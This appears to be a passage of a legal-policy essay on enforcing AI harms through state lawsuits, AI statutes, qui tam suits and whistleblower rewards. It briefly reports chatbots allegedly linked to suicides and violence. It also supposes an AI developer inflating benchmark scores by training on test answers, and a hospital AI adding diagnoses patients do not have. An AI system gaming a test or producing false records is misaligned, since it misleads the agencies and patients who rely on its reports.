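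Florida wants the court to bar OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and from collecting young children's data without consent. It also seeks triple and punitive damages, and fines of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. A violation counts as willful if the company should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of ChatGPT users in the state are under 13. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 such users, the maximum fine would be $200 million, even if no child could show a loss.

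On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix found that the eight states share the same lawyers and that long passages of their complaints are identical. The states' main claim is that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. Because they are suing over deception, they mainly have to prove that the safety claims were misleading, and they avoid much of the hardest part of the families' cases, which is proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

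Private plaintiffs had already made many of these harms public. In its section on violence and suicide, Florida describes ten cases, at least six of which had already led to private suits, including those by the Raines, the estate of Suzanne Adams and the Tumbler Ridge families. Florida takes Adam Raine's conversations from the complaint his parents had filed nine months earlier, and much of its account of a shooting at Florida State University from a suit a victim's widow had filed three weeks earlier. It also quotes diary entries that OpenAI's president had to read aloud at the trial of a suit by Elon Musk.

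Kentucky did much the same when it sued Character Technologies, citing the suicides of a 14-year-old and a 13-year-old, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. Megan Garcia had already sued over the death of her 14-year-old son. Kentucky wants civil penalties, a permanent court order and the company's profits from the conduct.

The states added claims over the collection of children's data and misleading advertisements. Few families would sue over either, because they lose little from them. Iowa has a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. For that part of their cases, the states cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face break-in, so they learned of it from the company and not from an injured user.

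State fines may also reduce the money available to victims. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) counted around 80 injury and state suits against OpenAI and argued that lawyers should now consider what would happen in a bankruptcy. If the company could not pay everyone, a large fine might leave less for injured families, unless the bankruptcy court ranked the fine behind their claims.

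### What the states obtained from Meta

The states' settlement with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the closest guide to what these suits could achieve. The states sued in October 2023, alleging that Meta had designed its apps to keep children using them compulsively, misled the public about the dangers and collected data from children under 13. The trial opened on August 18, 2026, and a federal judge entered the settlement as a binding judgment eight days later. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

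| Subject | What Meta must do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | Stop users under 18 after two hours | A parent can lift the limit; messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes do not count |
| Nights | Block users under 18 from midnight to 6 a.m. | A parent can lift the block; messaging still works |
| Age checks | Within a year, mistake no more than 10 percent of users aged 16 or 17 for adults, and 3 percent of those aged 13 to 15 | Looser targets apply to methods Meta builds itself |
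| Money | Pay the states about $12.2 billion over ten years | Another $5 billion is due only if rivals accept similar terms |

Published totals for the settlement differ. The $17 billion in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) is the maximum. The payment schedules add up to $12.19 billion guaranteed and at most $17.21 billion, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). The $18 billion in some reports includes a separate agreement with Texas, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

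Even $12.19 billion is only about 19 days of Meta's advertising revenue at the rate it reported for the second quarter of 2026. Florida stayed out of the deal, and its attorney general called the amount "peanuts", according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*. But total revenue is a poor measure of deterrence. It would be better to compare the amount with the harm the apps did to children, or with what Meta earned from the features that caused it, though the settlement includes no estimate of either.

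The product changes may matter more than the money, because a court order can make a company take a precaution even when q, the share of harm it pays for, is zero. If a judge ordered the heating company to do its $10 million of testing, and somebody checked that it obeyed, it would no longer matter that owners seldom sue. Meta has to accept an independent auditor with broad access to its records, who can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. An individual plaintiff might ask for such an order but would have much less power to negotiate one and no staff to supervise it.

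Officials also have to choose the right precaution, which Shavell considered regulation's main weakness. It is unclear whether two hours is the right limit, or how much it helps if teenagers who reach it can still send messages and watch long videos. The main time limits last only five years unless Snap, TikTok and YouTube all adopt similar ones.

Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, objects to the $5 billion that depends on those rivals. She has found no precedent for a company paying officials a bounty to impose particular rules on its competitors. A month later TikTok agreed to pay Alabama $116.2 million, and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general also settle. Alabama therefore has a financial reason to urge other states to accept TikTok's terms, whether or not those terms protect children well. Critics of class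 actions have long accused lawyers of a similar conflict of interest.

Most of Meta's settlement money will go to the states, not to people who say the company hurt them. The states may spend it on crisis lines, after-school programs and similar services. Individuals and the school districts with pending cases keep their right to sue, so Meta may have to pay private claims on top of the settlement.

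### AI laws that only officials can enforce

The suits against OpenAI and Meta rely mainly on laws that apply to businesses in general. States have also begun to pass laws specific to AI, and many leave enforcement to the attorney general. An exception is California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, which lets injured people sue.

| Law | Main requirements | Maximum penalty or award | Who can sue |
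|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The largest developers must publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents | $1 million per violation | Attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to SB 53, with reports due within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | Attorney general |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 2026 | Nobody may build or use AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or discriminate unlawfully, among other things | $200,000 per violation that cannot be fixed, $12,000 for others, $40,000 a day for continuing ones | Attorney general |
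| California SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Companion chatbots must make clear that they are not human and have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts | The victim's loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees | Anyone injured by a violation |

These fines are small for the companies involved. OpenAI is worth more than $850 billion, according to Florida's complaint. In Ramakrishnan's example, the safety program society would want costs $200 million, and no developer would pay for it to avoid a $1 million fine. New York's legislature approved fines of $10 million, and $30 million for repeat violations, but the governor negotiated them down.

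SB 53 requires developers to say what safety measures they will take, take them and report serious incidents to the state, but it does not require any particular safety program. Most of these steps cost little enough that a $1 million fine gives developers a reason to comply. The reports may be more valuable than the fines, because officials can learn from them about dangers that no victim has noticed. They are less useful to victims, since California exempts them from its public records law.

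The Texas law gives a company much less reason to act early. The attorney general must notify the company of a violation and allow 60 days to fix it before suing. If the heating company had the same right, it could skip its tests and run them only if it received a notice. Waiting could save it $10 million and would lose it nothing. The Texas law also requires intent, and evidence of a disparate impact is not enough to prove intent, so a case like *Mobley* would fail.

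SB 243 makes smaller claims worth bringing by requiring companies to pay the lawyers of users who win. A user with a modest injury might be entitled to only $1,000, well below the $5,000 that Shavell estimates a simple suit costs. Florida's attorney general wants a law that would impose heavy fines and outside monitors on companies whose chatbots are involved in crimes and require them to pay victims, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*.

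Federal law could override some of these statutes. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told his advisers to draft a bill that would override them. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself. That would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. Trump told the drafters to exempt child safety laws, so SB 243 may be less likely to be overridden than SB 53. Suits like Florida's rest on consumer protection and tort law, which a bill aimed at AI laws might not override.

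### The dispute over private rights of action

*Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a 2025 paper by Goldberg and Hansen for the center-left Progressive Policy Institute, argues that AI laws should leave enforcement to officials. When an AI system makes a mistake, the fault may lie with the developer, the business using it, the user or nobody. An official can find out which and decide whether to seek a fine or give the company a chance to correct the problem. A lawyer who keeps part of the penalty has a reason to sue in every case. Goldberg and Hansen would still let injured people sue for compensation under existing laws.

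Their main evidence comes from other statutes. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act entitles people to up to $1,500 for each unwanted call or text, even if it did them no harm. Private parties filed 2,788 cases under it in 2024, 67 percent more than the year before. One jury verdict led to an award of $925 million, which an appeals court sent back for reconsideration. Under the disability access law, one woman filed more than 600 suits in five years over hotel websites, though she had no plans to stay at the hotels.

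These examples are good evidence that fixed sums attract suits by people who lost nothing, but weaker evidence that there are too many suits. Americans receive billions of automated calls a month, and a rise in filings could mean that lawyers have become greedier or that more companies are breaking the law. The examples also don't count against SB 243, which allows suits only by people injured by a violation.

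Public enforcement of the same telephone law has been discouraging. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that the Federal Communications Commission had fined illegal callers $208 million since 2015 and collected $6,790. The fines cannot have deterred the callers much, though private suits against many of them would also have recovered little, because they were small or fraudulent operations with no money to take.

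Defenders of private suits say that agencies are too small to enforce the law alone. The EEOC reported receiving 88,531 new discrimination complaints in fiscal year 2024 and filing 111 lawsuits, about one for every 800 complaints. It resolves many more complaints by mediation or settlement, and some are unfounded, but an employer that refuses to settle still has little reason to expect the agency to sue. The FTC had about 1,300 employees in 2024 to handle both consumer protection and antitrust across most of the economy.

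A second concern is that enforcement depends on politics. A president can tell agencies to stop enforcing a rule, as happened with the rule behind Mobley's age claim. Most state attorneys general are elected, so they have a reason to pursue harms that voters have heard about, such as teenagers' suicides, before harms that few people have noticed, such as low scores from hiring software. But 51 attorneys general from both parties joined the Meta settlement, and state officials have taken action against AI companies without waiting for the federal government.

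States that are short of staff can hire private lawyers. Lawyers from Keller Postman, a private firm, signed Florida's complaint alongside the state's own. States often pay such firms a share of the money recovered, which brings back the profit motive that Goldberg and Hansen distrust. The arrangement keeps some of the public control they want, because an attorney general still decides whether to sue and on what terms to settle. The choice between officials and profit-seeking lawyers is therefore less stark than they suggest.

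### How officials learn of harm

Officials often depend on victims' complaints to decide what to investigate. New York City's enforcement of its hiring law relied mainly on complaints and produced almost nothing. The Texas AI law also relies on them. It requires the attorney general to set up a website for complaints and authorizes the office to demand a company's records once a complaint arrives there.

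A single complaint to an official can achieve much more than a private suit, however. Suppose the software ruined the valves of 500,000 heating customers, but only five of them, or one in 100,000, worked out the cause. If those five sued and won, the company would owe them $1,000 in total. If they complained to an attorney general who investigated and won a $100 million fine, the company would pay for all the harm, including the losses of the 499,995 customers who never suspected anything. If each customer independently has a one-in-100,000 chance of complaining, the attorney general has a more than 99 percent chance of receiving at least one complaint.

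The result changes if the office cannot follow up. If it sued over one complaint in 800, as the EEOC does, five complaints would have about a 0.6 percent chance of leading to a suit. The expected fine would be roughly $600,000, far too little to make $10 million of testing worthwhile. A sensible official would give priority to a defect that might affect half a million homes, but may not be able to tell from five complaints how widespread it is.

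Public enforcement can substitute for private suits when victims lack a lawyer, have too little at stake or have signed away their right to sue, provided that the agency has enough staff to act and can impose penalties close to the size of the harm. It can also help when a large majority of victims don't notice the harm, if a few do and complain. The public suits over ChatGPT add less, at least for deaths, because families had already found the harm, hired lawyers and sued.

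An agency that waits for complaints will miss harms that victims don't notice, as may happen with a biased hiring tool. To find them, it has to investigate without a complaint, for example by testing hiring software on matched applications or by reviewing a random sample of decisions, as the federal inspector general did with denied Medicare Advantage requests. Incident reports like those required by SB 53 can also help, but a developer can report only what it has found, and Ramakrishnan's warning that companies may avoid looking for dangers applies here too.

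## Rewarding insiders who sue for the government

A company's employees may know about a harm that victims and regulators have missed. An engineer at the heating company would have known that nobody ran the extra tests, and a data scientist might notice that a hiring tool gives older applicants lower grades. Neither has an injury to sue over. The False Claims Act lets such people bring qui tam suits, but only over fraud against the government.

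### How a False Claims Act suit works

Suppose an AI company bills a federal agency $10 million for safety tests it never ran, and an engineer there finds out. Under the Act, which is part of the U.S. Code, her suit would go through four steps:

1. She files a complaint under seal, so the company does not learn of it, and gives the government nearly all her important evidence.
2. The Justice Department investigates. It has 60 days, which a judge can extend.
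3. The department decides whether to join. If it joins, it runs the case and can settle even if she objects, provided a judge finds the settlement fair. If it declines, she can continue alone.
4. If the suit succeeds, the company owes three times the government's loss, which is $30 million here, plus penalties and her legal fees. She receives 15 to 25 percent of the proceeds if the department joined and 25 to 30 percent if it did not.

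Leaving penalties aside, she would earn between $4.5 million and $9 million, and the government would keep at least $21 million, more than twice what it lost. Triple damages also make up for some of the frauds that nobody reports. If companies paid triple damages on a third of such false bills, they would on average pay back what they took.

The engineer can sue even if the fraud did not harm her, as the Congressional Research Service's *Qui Tam* (2013) explains. She still meets the federal requirement of a concrete harm, because the Supreme Court held in 2000 that the False Claims Act assigns part of the government's claim to the person who sues.

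An insider also starts with knowledge that victims seldom have. An engineer who already knows what is wrong with the software doesn't have to work backward from an injury to its cause, as a victim does. Only one insider has to come forward. If 50 employees know about the missing tests and each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting them, the chance that at least one will is about 40 percent. If a reward raises each person's chance to 2 percent, the overall chance rises to about 64 percent.

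A reward achieves little if nobody inside the company knows about the harm. A vendor that never checked its hiring tool for age bias may have no employee with anything to report. The Act partly addresses this for fraud, because it treats deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth as knowledge. A company that bills the government for a product can therefore be liable for false claims about it even if the company avoided evidence that they were false.

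### What the suits have brought in

The Department of Justice's *Fraud Statistics* cover every fiscal year since Congress strengthened the Act in 1986.

| | Fiscal year 2025 | October 1986 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New qui tam suits | 1,297 | 18,253 |
| Settlements and judgments in qui tam suits | $5.34 billion | $60.97 billion |
| Part of that from suits the department declined to join | $2.29 billion | $7.86 billion |
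| Awards to relators | $0.33 billion | $9.96 billion |
| Settlements and judgments in other cases under the Act | $1.55 billion | $24.68 billion |

Qui tam suits have accounted for about 71 percent of the money since 1986. Both the number of suits and the total amount set records in 2025, but the amount includes judgments the government has not collected. *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*, by the TAF Coalition, a group that supports whistleblowers, cites a $1.6 billion judgment against the drug company Janssen and a $290 million judgment against CVS Caremark, both on appeal. Without them, the qui tam total would be about $3.45 billion, still the highest since 2014, not adjusted for inflation.

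These sums are small compared with most estimates of fraud. *Private Enforcement's Pathways* (Engstrom 2014) cites an FBI estimate that fraud took 3 to 10 percent of the roughly $2 trillion Americans spent on health care, or $60 billion to $200 billion a year. Health cases under the Act recovered about $1.5 billion in fiscal year 2007. Much of the fraud was against private insurers and patients, whom the Act does not protect. But even if only a third of it was against the government, companies would have paid back only 2 to 8 percent of what they took from the government. The fraud estimate is rough, but fraud would still have been profitable on average unless the estimate was several times too high.

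### Who exposes fraud

The best evidence that rewards bring insiders forward comes from Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* They identified who exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills and insiders can often sue on its behalf, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

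Health care differs from other industries in more than its rewards. Its employees may see more of the evidence, for example, because billing records pass through many hands. The study also covers only frauds that came to light, so it cannot show how many would have stayed hidden without rewards. Employees might have reported some frauds that an auditor or journalist would later have exposed anyway. Still, the gap is large, and it fits what the study found about the consequences of speaking out. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, the person said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their job.

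Some relators are outsiders. "Professional" relators, who sue repeatedly and often investigate companies from outside, account for nearly a fifth of filings, according to Stanford Law School's *David Freeman Engstrom on Qui Tam*. *Harnessing the Private Attorney General* (Engstrom, 2012), a study of more than 4,000 suits, found that repeat relators win less often than people who sue once, but recover much more when they win. Law firms that specialize in these suits win more often and uncover larger frauds than less experienced firms. Business competitors also sue, and they often win but recover little, according to *Empirics on qui tam relators as private AGs* (Tushnet, 2012).

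Outsiders may now be filing a growing share of the suits. New suits outside health care and defense rose from 324 in fiscal year 2023 to 798 in 2025. TAF Coalition says the department appears to attribute the growth to "data miners" who use AI to search public data for signs of fraud. The department has invited more suits of this kind. They do not require an employee to come forward, but they work only where the evidence is public, as with some government spending records. The data needed to test a private employer's hiring software are usually private.

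### Weak suits, delay and private profit

Critics say the rewards attract a "gold rush" of bad cases. About 90 percent of the suits the Justice Department joins succeed, while about 90 percent of those it declines fail. The department may be declining weak cases, or its involvement may help win the cases it joins. Engstrom found evidence that merit affects which suits the department joins, but also that it chooses strategically. It is less likely, for example, to join suits against the hundred largest companies. Its refusal to join is therefore an imperfect sign that a case is bad.

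Engstrom rejects the gold rush claim based on his larger study of about 6,000 suits. Filings leveled off at around 400 a year between 1997 and 2008, and growth in federal health and defense spending could explain much of their rise over the whole period. The median recovery also stayed fairly steady at about $1 million. But his data end in 2013, when relators filed 757 suits. In *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave*, Law360's Bantz (2026) reports concern that AI-assisted suits are exposing more companies to false allegations. A relator who loses has to pay the company's legal fees only if the suit was clearly frivolous or meant to harass. If AI makes complaints almost free to produce, that rule may not discourage enough weak ones.

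A second objection is that relators may wait while the damages grow. If the AI company submitted $1 million in false bills every month, a relator expecting 20 percent of triple damages would gain $600,000 for each month she kept quiet. But waiting is risky because only the government may bring a second suit based on the same facts, so she gets nothing if a colleague files first.

There is little direct evidence on how often relators wait, but interviews suggest that many first try to stop the fraud. *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010) reports interviews with 26 relators from successful cases. Of the 22 who were insiders, 18 had first raised the problem inside the company. These relators were describing their own conduct and had all won, so the share among all insider relators may be lower.

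The seal can cause a longer delay than the relator does. About 3,000 suits were still under seal when Engstrom collected his data, many from the previous five years. Secrecy helps the government investigate billing fraud, but it would be dangerous in a suit over an AI product that was still hurting people.

The third objection is that private people profit from enforcing public law. *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020), from the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform, would cap each award at $15 million, and at 10 percent of the proceeds for relators who skip their employer's internal reporting system. The $15 million cap would affect few people, since even a 30 percent share of the median recovery of $1 million is only $300,000. But it would reduce rewards in the largest cases, and an AI researcher with tens of millions of dollars in company stock may have more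 than $15 million to lose by speaking out.

Engstrom takes more seriously the related concern that profit leads relators to stretch the law. Companies that receive federal money often certify that they comply with other laws. Relators have argued that when such a certification is false, so is every bill that follows it. With this argument, they can enforce laws that Congress never let private people enforce. In 2016 the Supreme Court accepted some of these claims, but only if the violation was important to the government's decision to pay.

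### The constitutional challenge in Zafirov

A court ruling could end qui tam suits under the Act. In 2019 Clarissa Zafirov, a family doctor, sued her employer and several other companies, alleging that they had exaggerated how ill their patients were to collect more from Medicare. In 2024 Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle dismissed the case. She reasoned that relators wield so much government power that they are federal officers, and the Constitution requires the president, a court or a department head to appoint such officers. Miller & Chevalier's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* notes that no court had ruled this way before, and that her decision drew on doubts three Supreme Court justices had expressed.

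On September 1, 2026, a federal appeals court unanimously reversed her. It held that relators are not officers because they do not occupy a "continuing position" established by law, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds FCA's Qui Tam Provisions Against Appointments Clause Challenge*. Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) explains that the case went back to the lower court to consider two other arguments: that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, and that relators interfere with the president's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed.

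Four other federal appeals courts have upheld qui tam suits, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The defendants had until November 30 to ask the Supreme Court to take the case. Janssen has raised the same arguments in its appeal of the $1.6 billion judgment, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*. If the Supreme Court sided with the defendants, only the government's own lawyers could sue under the Act. State laws that let private people sue on a state's behalf would probably survive, because the defendants' arguments concern the powers of the federal president.

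### AI harms the Act already reaches

One suit under the Act has already involved a company accused of rigging its software to pass a test. The company, eClinicalWorks, sold electronic health records software to doctors, who could get federal payments for using certified software. To pass certification, the software had to retrieve any drug code from a standard database. According to the Justice Department, the company instead typed into the software only the 16 codes it knew the test would use. A technician who had worked with the software at a New York City jail noticed problems and sued. In 2017 the company agreed to pay $155 million without admitting liability, and the technician received about $30 million.

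An AI company could face a similar suit if it trained a model on the answers to a government benchmark and then used the model's score to sell it to an agency. *Understanding the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, by Brown, LLC, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, describes lying about benchmarks or completed work in an AI contract as ordinary fraud. The False Claims Act also covers contractors that knowingly break the cybersecurity rules in their contracts, according to the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*.

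False billing is the other main application. If a hospital's AI adds diagnoses that patients do not have and the hospital knowingly bills Medicare for treating those conditions, an employee can sue. An honest software error is not fraud, but a hospital that discovers the error and keeps the money may be liable for knowingly failing to repay the government.

The Act might also reach some harm to patients. The government pays Medicare Advantage insurers to provide the care that Medicare covers. If an insurer knowingly used an algorithm to deny that care, a relator could argue that the insurer's claims for payment were false. The suit would be difficult because she would have to prove what the insurer knew and that the government would have cared enough to withhold payment. An employee who had seen the algorithm's error rate would be in a much better position to sue than a patient who had received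 only a denial letter.

These suits don't cover most harm to private people, because the company that caused it took no money from the government. That excludes the heating customers, the deepfake victim, the families suing over chatbots, and the rejected applicant in *Mobley* if the employer is private. Even when a company also defrauds an agency with the same product, damages are based on the agency's loss. Suppose a company makes false safety claims to win a $1 million federal contract, and its product does $100 million of harm to other customers. Triple damages would be at most $3 million, or 3 percent of the private harm.

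Legislatures can extend qui tam beyond public money. California and Illinois already let private people sue over fraud against private insurance companies.

### Workers who sue for the state of California

California's Private Attorneys General Act, in force since January 2004, lets workers sue their employers for labor law penalties that only the state could otherwise collect. The worker sues on the state's behalf and can seek penalties for violations against coworkers too. She must first notify the state labor agency, which may take up the case itself.

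Suppose an AI scheduling tool leaves 1,000 workers without time for their legally required meal breaks. At the usual penalty of $100 per worker per pay period, the employer could owe $2.6 million for a year of 26 pay periods. The workers would receive 35 percent of that, or $910,000, and the state would receive the rest. The workers' share was 25 percent until a reform took effect in the summer of 2024. Business groups agreed to the reform as a compromise and dropped a ballot measure to repeal the law.

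The reform also rewards employers for finding problems themselves. An employer that took all reasonable steps to obey the law before receiving a complaint, such as auditing its payroll and correcting errors, generally owes no more than 15 percent of the penalty, or $390,000 in the example. One that takes those steps within 60 days after a complaint owes at most 30 percent. A similar rule could make AI companies less tempted to avoid tests that might reveal a danger. California's rule still makes the employer pay something, whereas the Texas AI law lets a company escape liability by fixing a violation after it receives notice.

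The California law also limits the effect of mandatory arbitration. Employers can often send a worker's own claim to an arbitrator, but the California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that the worker can still go to court to seek penalties for violations against her coworkers.

The law is a weaker answer to hidden harm. Since the reform, a worker can generally sue only over the kinds of violation she has personally suffered. Workers know when they miss lunch, but they may not know that software has cut minutes from their recorded hours. The programmer who wrote that software could not sue unless it had cut her own hours. The law also protects only employees, so a job applicant rejected by hiring software could not use it. To expose hidden AI harms, a legislature would have to copy the False Claims Act more closely by letting uninjured insiders sue.

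### Awards without a right to sue

A government can instead pay insiders for information and decide itself whether to sue. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in cases with penalties of more than $1 million. Schneier, in *AI and the SEC Whistleblower Program*, reports that the agency received more than 3,000 tips in 2012 and now gets more than 50 a day. It has paid whistleblowers about $2 billion in total, including nearly $600 million in 2023. In March 2024 the Justice Department announced a pilot program that would also pay for tips, according to Ballard Spahr (2024).

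This approach spares companies from defending weak suits that the government would not bring. It also avoids the argument in *Zafirov*, because officials control every case. But a tip achieves nothing if the agency ignores it, and an agency that receives 50 tips a day has about 18,000 a year to review. A relator, by contrast, can continue alone if the Justice Department declines the case. These suits have produced $7.86 billion since 1986, although some of it is still on appeal. An awards program would have recovered much of that money only if officials had pursued the cases themselves.

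Schneier compares the SEC's program to tax farming, in which governments let private collectors keep part of the taxes they raised. The collectors abused taxpayers to get quick revenue. He expects the problem to get worse as people use AI to search for violations. The comparison fits outsiders who generate tips in bulk better than an employee who reports one serious danger and may lose her job. An agency could treat the two groups differently by paying only for information that was not already public.

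### Protection for AI workers, but few rewards

Most American proposals on AI whistleblowers would protect them from retaliation without paying them for what they report. According to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, that bipartisan Senate bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who in good faith report AI security vulnerabilities or violations, even if they cannot prove that anyone broke the law. It would also cover reports that a company failed to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI to public safety, public health or national security, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. Gordon Schnell, a whistleblower lawyer at Constantine Cannon, supports the bill but notes that it offers no rewards.

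| Law or bill | Protects against retaliation | Pays for information | Lets insiders sue for the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act | Yes | Yes | Yes, over fraud against the government |
| SEC program | Yes | Yes | No |
| California SB 53 | Yes, for some safety staff at large AI developers | No | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Yes | No | No |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act (bill) | Yes | Yes, for reports of illegal chip exports | No |

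The last bill, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, comes closest to a reward program for AI. It would pay people who report smuggling of advanced chips, so it would not help people injured by an AI product. No pending bill appears to let AI workers sue for a penalty when a company endangers the public, or to offer them a share of that penalty.

Laws that protect whistleblowers from retaliation are easier to pass than laws that reward them. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes protection as an area of surprising agreement between people who fought bitterly over other AI safety rules. Protection makes up for part of what an employee loses by speaking out. Under the False Claims Act, for example, an employee who suffers retaliation can get her job back with double back pay. But protection gives her no added reason to report,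 and a court order cannot easily restore her standing with colleagues or future employers.

Adding a reward would help only if the penalties were large enough for a share of them to persuade insiders to sue. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so a 30 percent award would be at most $300,000 for each one, which is less than many AI researchers earn in a year.

Rewarding insiders also requires a rule that the company has broken. If the Tumbler Ridge families are right that OpenAI's leaders overruled safety staff who wanted to call the police, several insiders knew of the danger months before anyone died. But unless a law required OpenAI to call the police, it would have owed no penalty from which to reward an employee who reported its decision.
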